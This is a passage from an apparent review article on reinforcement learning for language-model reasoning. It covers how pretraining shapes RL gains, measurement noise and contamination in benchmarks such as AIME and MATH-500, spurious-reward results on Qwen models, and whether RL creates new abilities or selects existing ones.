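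Another experiment used two story settings in pretraining. The first appeared in problems of every difficulty up to 20 operations. The second appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two operations, and the experiment varied its share of the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in it, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used that setting. At 1%, or 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, it learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations. The model could therefore combine simple steps into long solutions it had never seen in that setting, but only if it already knew the steps.

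Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning at equal cost. They estimate the cost of reinforcement learning, in tokens of ordinary training, as

T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of prompts, r = 6 the number of rollouts for each and L = 2,048 the length in tokens. One prompt therefore costs as much as about 20,500 tokens of mid-training.

Mid-training and reinforcement learning both used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems in that range, pass@1 was highest with a split of 80% mid-training and 20% reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a larger share of reinforcement learning worked better, but combining it with some mid-training still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

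### A law for chess

None of these studies measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes as pretraining continues. Doing so with ordinary language models would take many compute-intensive runs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made this practical by using chess. They trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, and the vocabulary has only 81.

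SFT then taught the models to reason in chess moves. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue. The researchers merged these into a tree, wrote it out branch by branch and added the best line at the end. The fine-tuned models wrote a similar tree before they played. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The researchers removed from the pretraining data every game that contained a position from the puzzles.

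One study tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Within a fixed compute budget, more pretraining gives a better starting point but leaves less computation for reinforcement learning. At small budgets, the best split gave almost all of the computation to pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for too little pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

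These figures are for pass@1. Reinforcement learning did much less for pass@16, which stayed almost flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16.

The researchers summarize the pass@1 results on puzzles of intermediate difficulty in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the score after reinforcement learning with compute C, and C_ref is a fixed reference of 10^20 operations. L is the pretraining loss on games the model has not seen. N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C.

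Pretraining affects both terms. Models with a lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at 10^16 operations to −0.99 at 10^20. The gain per tenfold increase, g, grew roughly in line with the logarithm of T (a correlation of 0.84), and model size had a weaker effect.

As an invented example, suppose one checkpoint scores 40% at the reference amount of reinforcement learning compute and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while a checkpoint with more pretraining scores 55% and gains 7. With a hundredth of that compute, they would score 30% and 41%. More reinforcement learning therefore widens the better-pretrained model's lead, from 11 points to 15.

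The loss predicted scores after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores before it started. This may be related to Wang and colleagues' finding that extra mid-training did not change Llama's scores on base-model tests but helped after reinforcement learning.

Shen and colleagues combined the formula with a standard law for pretraining loss to estimate the best split for budgets they had not tried. The estimated share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. This may be because, at a fixed model size, each doubling of pretraining data lowers the loss by less than the one before, while in this formula each doubling of reinforcement learning adds the same amount to the score. That can't continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%. The formula covers only the part of the curve before scores level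 off, so it doesn't show where the gains would stop.

### Which moves became more likely?

The researchers also used chess to study how reinforcement learning changed individual decisions. They sampled 128 reasoning traces for each puzzle to estimate the probability of every legal move before and after training. If training had only sharpened the model's preferences, raising all the old probabilities to the same power and rescaling them would reproduce the new ones. This formula fit the new probabilities only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions.

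On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked highly, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved.

Ordinary sampling can still find a move whose probability is below 5%. A move with a probability of 3%, for example, has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. The result therefore doesn't show that training finds moves the model would practically never play. Training also made the models consider more alternatives at each point, but it didn't make them look further ahead, and they still had trouble with lines longer than five moves.

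### The check in mathematics

To see whether the pattern holds for ordinary text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They took 14 checkpoints, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on about 25,000 problems. Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

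This supports the general pattern but not the full formula. All the checkpoints came from one training run of one model, so the loss fell as the number of tokens rose. The experiment cannot show whether the loss or the number of tokens mattered, or what changes with model size.

### From small models to frontier models

The studies that controlled pretraining or mid-training applied reinforcement learning to models with at most 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, has 671 billion. DeepSeek tested large models, but these differed in architecture and pretraining data as well as size. None of these experiments isolates the effect of pretraining at the scale where the largest gains appeared.

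The numbers are unlikely to carry over to other settings. Shen and colleagues warn that chess answers can be checked exactly and require no general knowledge. They also found their best split by counting arithmetic operations. The same number of operations can take very different amounts of time in pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a company that pays for hardware by the hour might choose another split.

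The 1% threshold is just as uncertain. A large model might learn to check its work in one subject and apply the habit in another, which would lower the exposure it needs in each. But size doesn't guarantee such habits. Gandhi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, yet it rarely backtracked and showed all four habits less often than Qwen2.5-3B.

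The claim about timing is also hard to test with these studies, because none of them applies R1-Zero's long training to a base model from 2022. They show that poor preparation can prevent most of the gain, and that training on the right text can fix this. Some of that text now comes from models that have already had reinforcement learning, as in the distilled solutions used for Llama. Earlier reinforcement learning may therefore explain part of a newer base model's readiness, which makes the contributions of the two stages harder to separate.

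## How much of the reported gain is measurement error?

Few researchers can afford to train large models, so much of the open research on reinforcement learning uses small ones, often from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A typical paper applies a new reward or algorithm for a few hundred steps and reports the change on a handful of mathematics benchmarks. The reported change can be misleading if the test is too small, if the test setup makes the starting model look weaker than it is, or if the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Since 2025, researchers have found evidence of all three problems in well-known work.

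### Thirty questions

AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model answers each problem correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score in a single run is

√( p(1 − p) / 30 )

At p = 0.5, the standard error of a single run is 0.091, or about 9 points. The difference between a run before training and a run after has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured gain of six points is weak evidence that training improved the model. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the standard error of a single run is only 2.2 points.

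Repeating the test helps up to a point. Suppose the 30 problems range evenly from impossible to certain for a model that averages 50%. Luck in sampling the answers then contributes 7.5 points of error, and luck in which problems the contest happened to include contributes 5.3. Averaging 64 runs cuts the first figure to 0.9 but leaves the second unchanged. (Comparing two models on the same contest cancels some of it.)

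Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this instability on nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, running each test with 20 random seeds. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, the largest on AIME and on AMC, a 40-problem contest. Independent answers to AIME's 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the 15-point figure is probably the gap between high and low runs. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved AIME scores by up to 8. Published evaluations differed in all these respects. Some sampled one answer per problem and others 64, and limits on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

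Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one set of conditions. Several developers had applied reinforcement learning to the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and their improvements on the 2024 AIME all fell within the spread of the starting model's scores. Reinforcement learning worked better on base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, but the resulting models often scored below Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions. The trained models' scores also dropped significantly on the 2025 AIME. Open-Reasoner-Zero was a consistent exception.

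Supervised fine-tuning held up better in these tests, which the paper counts as an advantage of the method. But the fine-tuned models the paper examined most closely had learned from R1's outputs, so their gains came indirectly from reinforcement learning on a much larger model.

### One training problem

A 37-point gain on MATH-500 is too large to be noise, but a weak baseline can explain much of it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. With the best problem, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems.

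Another problem did nearly as well. It asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70. Before training, 58% of the model's answers were already 12.7 or 12.70. The answer key had 12.8, which is slightly wrong, and correcting it made little difference to the result.

A problem the model can nearly solve adds almost no knowledge, so the training must have brought out something already in the model. Wang and colleagues tested how much of the gain came only from giving answers in a form the evaluation program could read. The program looks for a final answer inside a box command, and the untrained model supplied one only 60% of the time. In one control, they trained the model with a reward of 1 for any boxed answer, right or wrong. In another, they did no training and put the sail problem, with a solution the model had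 written, into the prompt. The table gives MATH-500 scores in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| Solved sail problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 75.4 |
| Reward for any boxed answer, sail problem | 65.4 | n/a |
| Reward for the listed answer, sail problem | 72.8 | 79.2 |
| Reward for correct answers, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 78.6 |

For the smaller model, the box reward produced 29 of the 37 points gained from the sail problem. For the larger model, a worked example in the prompt produced 24 of the 28 points without changing the weights.

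"Format" here includes whether the model finishes its answer as well as whether it puts the answer in a box. When a second language model looked for correct answers anywhere in the text, it gave the untrained model almost the same score, so few correct answers had been missed because they were outside the box. But the untrained model often failed to finish, and about 40% of its outputs on MATH-500 fell into repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The Llama model had much less to gain from better formatting, and training on the sail problem raised its score by only 5 points.

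Correctness still added something, since rewarding the listed answer beat the box reward by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 points on average across six benchmarks. The model also kept improving on the tests long after it had mastered its one training problem, even after its reasoning on that problem had become multilingual gibberish. Wang and colleagues suggest that an added entropy bonus kept the model producing new approaches and occasional mistakes, so the gradient never quite vanished.

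*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem mixing several subjects worked even better. Such broad gains from so little data are easier to explain as better use of existing knowledge than as new learning.

### Random rewards

If much of the gain comes from what the model learned in earlier training, the reward may hardly need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under each of five rewards. One reward was assigned by coin toss. Another was given only for wrong answers. For that one, they kept the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded outputs that matched it. The table gives gains in percentage points.

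| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Model's own majority answer | 27.1 | n/a |
| Specific wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's knowledge cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, or at most about one problem.

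Other models mostly did not benefit. Two OLMo 2 models with 7 billion parameters improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, and stayed roughly flat when rewarded by coin toss or for wrong answers. Llama models usually failed to improve with these rewards and sometimes got worse. When Shao and colleagues repeated one-example training on ten models, they also found few gains outside the Qwen family.

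The size of the Qwen gains also depends on the starting score, which was 49.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines in seven popular papers, including this one and the one-example study, against scores from official releases and standardized tests. Standardized testing gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 64% on MATH-500. From that baseline, the model gained about 6 points with the coin toss instead of 21, 14 with correct rewards instead of 29, and nothing with the box reward. In several of the papers, the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model.

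A reader of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* objected that a better test might also raise the trained model's score, in which case the original gain could stand. The critics agreed that retesting both models would be best, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained weights from the papers they criticized had not been released. The lower figures therefore cast doubt on the reported gains without measuring the true ones. They do show that a better prompt or different sampling settings could produce some of the improvement these papers credit to training.

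### How could a coin toss help?

With a random reward, a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues argue in their revised paper of February 2026 that clipping prevents this. Once a token's probability passes the upper clipping limit, only negative advantages affect the update, so on average the probability is pushed back down. Below the lower limit, only positive advantages have an effect, so on average it is pushed up.

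With the usual limits of 20% either way, these pushes keep a token with probability 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so only the upward push affects it. Training then reinforces the tokens the model already strongly prefers, much as a constant reward had sharpened translation models.

Qwen2.5-Math tends to write Python-style code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model did this in about 65% of its answers on MATH-500, and 60.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code. Prompts and rewards designed to elicit code also raised the model's score.

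Writing code more often probably explains less than half of the gain. The model's accuracies with code (60.9%) and without it (28.0%) reproduce the starting score of 49.4 when 65% of answers use code (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0). If 90% of answers used code and the accuracies stayed the same, the score would be 57.6, a gain of about 8 points out of the 21 reported. Even a model that always wrote code would reach only 60.9, compared with 70.8 after the coin-toss training. Answers with code, without code, or both must therefore also have become more accurate, perhaps because more of them reached a readable conclusion.

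The clipping account is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident, but that this alone is not enough to improve it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, cites work in which the clipping bias was too small to provide a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

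The starting model and the prompt also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a math problem sharply changed the result, and the same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to the instruction eliciting useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

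### Memorized test problems

A simpler explanation is that Qwen had already seen the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reproduce the rest of a benchmark problem from its beginning. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question about 2^24 being a perfect nth power word for word, then solved it. The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem from its first 60%.

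| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The drop to zero on newer tests is strong evidence of contamination, because skill at guessing how contest problems continue would have worked on those tests too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, but only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Alibaba acknowledged possible contamination on MATH in its technical report on Qwen2.5-Math.

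*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises the question of why the model scored so low before training if it had memorized so much. The prompt may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping problems in Alibaba's chat template sharply lowered the base models' scores. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to what it could already do without the template.

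To remove memory as a factor, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, each a random expression with a set number of operations. Exact answers have many decimals, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost never have paid out. They gave partial credit instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the true one (a tiny constant keeps the last division safe when b is zero). If the true answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,500 earns about 0.495, while one that is off by 0.001 earns almost 1.

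They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed the best score the untrained model had reached in 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on problems with five operations, and the gains faded on problems with ten. Rewarding wrong answers by inverting the score made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, made spurious rewards work. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because long decimal arithmetic is very different from contest mathematics, and a habit that helps with one may be useless for the other. The 2025 AIME is a closer comparison, and the gains from spurious rewards nearly vanished there too, but its 30 problems leave a wide margin of error. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the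 competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Which results hold up?

The 2025 abstract of *Spurious Rewards* suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining, but the revised 2026 abstract states that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements". The paper, as published at the ICML conference, recommends testing several model families and including a spurious reward as a control, as a drug trial includes a placebo.

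Many claims of small gains fail these checks. A lead of a few points on one year's AIME does not show which of two algorithms is better, especially after a single run. A method that needs no correct answers may only have trained Qwen to finish its solutions. Contamination also weakens the earlier comparison of Qwen and Llama after training on MATH, because Qwen's earlier training data may have included many of the problems. It is less of a concern for the Countdown and chess experiments, which did not depend on published mathematics benchmarks.

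R1-Zero's gain is much harder to dismiss as measurement error. Its base model's score may be too low for the same reasons as Qwen's, but R1-Zero also beat DeepSeek-V3 by 39 points on the 2024 AIME. That lead is three times the standard error of the difference between two single runs, and DeepSeek averaged many runs, which reduces the error. R1 also kept a large lead over V3 on the 2025 contest, which neither model could have memorized.

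## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

R1-Zero's lead in contest mathematics is too large to be measurement error, but the score alone doesn't show what training changed. One explanation, called here the selection view, is that reinforcement learning makes the base model's occasional correct answers more common. Another, the discovery view, is that training produces solutions the base model would almost never have written.

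"Practically never" needs a number, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Researchers usually let the base model try each problem 128 to 1,024 times, and treat a problem as out of reach if every attempt fails. This test is coarse. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that after 256 failures the true success probability could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A problem that the model solves on average once in a thousand attempts would go unsolved in 77% of tests with 256 attempts.

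### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Pass@k at large k measures coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but coverage at large k falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

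| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The trained model is more than 20 times as accurate with one attempt, yet the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts.

This loss can happen even if the reward doesn't favor it. With eight rollouts per problem, a problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts has an 85% chance of yielding no correct answer, in which case it provides no training signal for GRPO. Updates from other problems still change the same weights and can make the approach needed for this problem less likely.

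### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 base models to versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They also tested two models known for strong AIME scores, including the one from the DAPO project. Every model got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

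On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems than the base models at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the trained models with strong scores led their base models by nearly 30 points at first but fell behind as k grew.

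The starting and trained models solved mostly the same problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues then ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems and tracked pass@1 and pass@256 on those problems and on 821 others.

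| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Overfitting may explain much of the decline. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 training problems almost 29 times. Most of the loss in coverage on other problems came after step 150, when training was still raising pass@1 quickly on the training problems but barely improving it elsewhere. In a comparison of six algorithms, three ended with slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the other problems. The evidence that coverage hardly grew is therefore stronger than the evidence that it must shrink.

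Less varied output explains only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight also raised coverage slightly.

They also claim, more strongly, that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own more typical answers. Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can obscure an improbable step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only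 about 1.4%, even though that token could be the idea that solves the problem.

Distilling R1 into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did raise coverage above the base model's at every k, so the test can detect gains from some kinds of training. R1 had itself learned through reinforcement learning, but from a far larger base model, so we can't tell from this result whether the added solutions first came from that larger model or from reinforcement learning.

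### Does pass@k reward lucky guesses?

One objection is that a model with enough attempts will hit the right answer by accident. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME, where there are 1,000 possible answers. A program guessing at random that many times would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once, so it would solve about 19 out of 30 problems on average. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model with more varied answers would still get more problems right by accident than a trained model that keeps repeating the same answers.

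Yue and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models were guessing correct answers. On GSM8K, they read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the problems a model solved less than 5% of the time. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. For AIME, they asked the base model to answer without reasoning and removed every problem it sometimes got right that way. The curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 problems looked similar to those for the full set. Among the hardest AIME problems, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

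These readings were somewhat generous. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model's method is sound, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Its answer, 73, is right only because the two mistakes cancel in the subtraction.

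Programming gives a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident, and the programming curves followed the same pattern. Guessing makes the AIME results at very large k doubtful, but it can't explain the whole finding. Whether the reasoning is scored still matters. Cai and colleagues cite studies that score it along with the answer and reach a more favorable view of RLVR.

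### Problems the model never solved

The crossing curves come mostly from tests on which base models already have high coverage. Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts before any reinforcement learning, which leaves almost no room to detect a new ability. Testing the discovery view requires problems on which the base model's coverage is near zero.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a text language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given color sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts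 at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. If the puzzles are about equally hard, 12,800 failures imply a success rate below roughly 0.02%.

GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward produced no improvement, because every rollout failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of factories passing every test. They continued training from that point with the right-or-wrong reward, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising sharply. The final model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

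This is the clearest evidence for discovery in the dispute. It also shows that 128 attempts reveal little about what training can reach. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 rollouts. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, about 35 of them would be correct factories that the algorithm could reinforce.

The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and leveled off, and the model never solved a puzzle completely. Starting with easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Puzzles about recognizing color patterns prepared the model for the target family, while equally difficult ones that treated the colors as binary numbers did not.

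Longer training on ordinary rewards may also extend coverage. Sun and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, as showing gains beyond the base model on puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters, which the base model did badly at. This need not contradict the falling coverage in the table above. Yue and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 2,000 mathematics problems, about two thirds of which the base model could already solve, and they left open whether training on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

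### Building long solutions from known steps

Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as one ability. Take a task with 20 steps, and suppose the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Anyone who looks at single steps sees only selection, since the base model took every one of them regularly. Anyone who looks at whole tasks sees solutions that the base model would practically never have produced. (The calculation assumes that steps succeed independently and that one mistake ruins the task.)

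Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this kind of composition with 25 invented functions that transform strings and have meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions by rejection fine-tuning. The researchers gave the model each function's definition while it generated example solutions, but removed the definitions before training it on those solutions, so it had to memorize what each function does. The researchers then trained it on nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. They tested it on nested calls of functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

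The table gives approximate accuracy in percent on these held-out functions.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | under 3 | n/a |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27–30 | 15 |

Training on pairs thus carried over to longer chains, while more practice on single functions did not. The model still chained functions imperfectly. For comparison, a model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time and made no chaining errors would score about 81% on chains of two, 73% on chains of three and 66% on chains of four.

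Yuan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning substantially raised pass@k on the hard compositions, where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. They use the phrase "reranking illusion" for what happens when a benchmark mixes such problems with easier ones. Training only makes existing solutions more frequent on the easy problems, and averaging the scores obscures the new solutions on the hard problems.

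The poor result of rejection fine-tuning is surprising, given how closely the method resembles the simplest reinforcement learning. But GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and it draws new rollouts far more often than rejection fine-tuning, which works in rounds. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

A later paper, *Select and Improve* (2026), reached a less hopeful result. It chained arithmetic problems over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, so that each answer fed into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already seen two-part chains in supervised fine-tuning. Without those two-part chains, it brought no improvement, although the model could do every part separately. The paper notes the tension with Yuan's result. The length of the training problems may explain the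 difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model probably got right some of the time from the start. A model that has never chained problems may fail every five-part chain and so receive no reward to learn from.

Results in more realistic subjects are also mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, and found that they almost always failed on problems that needed two skills together. In most settings, accuracy also stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. Sun and colleagues found much better transfer when a model wrote programs to simulate a bouncing ball. They trained it on rotating containers, moving containers, gravity and other features one at a time. It then wrote correct programs for 60–70% of tasks in several new combinations, compared with almost none before. They suggest that skills combine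 more easily in code because the model can join two pieces of a simulation, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect its parts. Their model also stayed near zero on cases that needed a different approach, such as starting positions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

Training directly on combined problems seems to be more effective. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the model had to solve one to get a value for the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69%, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%. The scores of 40% and 58% are far from zero, so the gains also fit the selection view. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on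 combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combination.

Pass@k can't show whether a model has learned a reusable method or a set of familiar patterns. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined this in Countdown, the number puzzle from the experiments on backtracking. It represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and used tree shapes it had not seen, which suggests that it reused the smaller calculations. The model learned balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weak on trees that lean to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

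Most of these results are harder to interpret because a "new" combination may have appeared somewhere in the trillions of tokens used for pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial grammar with a known pretraining distribution. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also avoided it in their word-problem experiments, where reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on problems somewhat beyond the pretraining range.

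### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

If a model never solves a problem, developers can also show it a solution. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that a model rarely or never solved. In each round, they picked 20 to 43 of these problems, had a teacher model write solutions, fine-tuned on those solutions, and then ran GRPO on a suitable range of problems. They ran three rounds on each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

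Pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 points above the starting models' across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, but the changes ranged from −18.2 points for a Llama model on MATH500 to +24.4 for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. The crossing that Yue and colleagues found is therefore common but doesn't always occur.

The study is weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself creates abilities. The teacher's solutions are a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to raise coverage. Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model given the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1 gets 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 16.7% with 256, while DeepSeek's earlier distilled models of about that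 size scored over 50% with one attempt. Cai and colleagues don't state a limit on answer length, but a tight one would cut off long reasoning, and training could then raise coverage just by teaching the models to finish. The paper also gives the same model's pass@1 on MATH500 as 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.

### How much changes inside the model?

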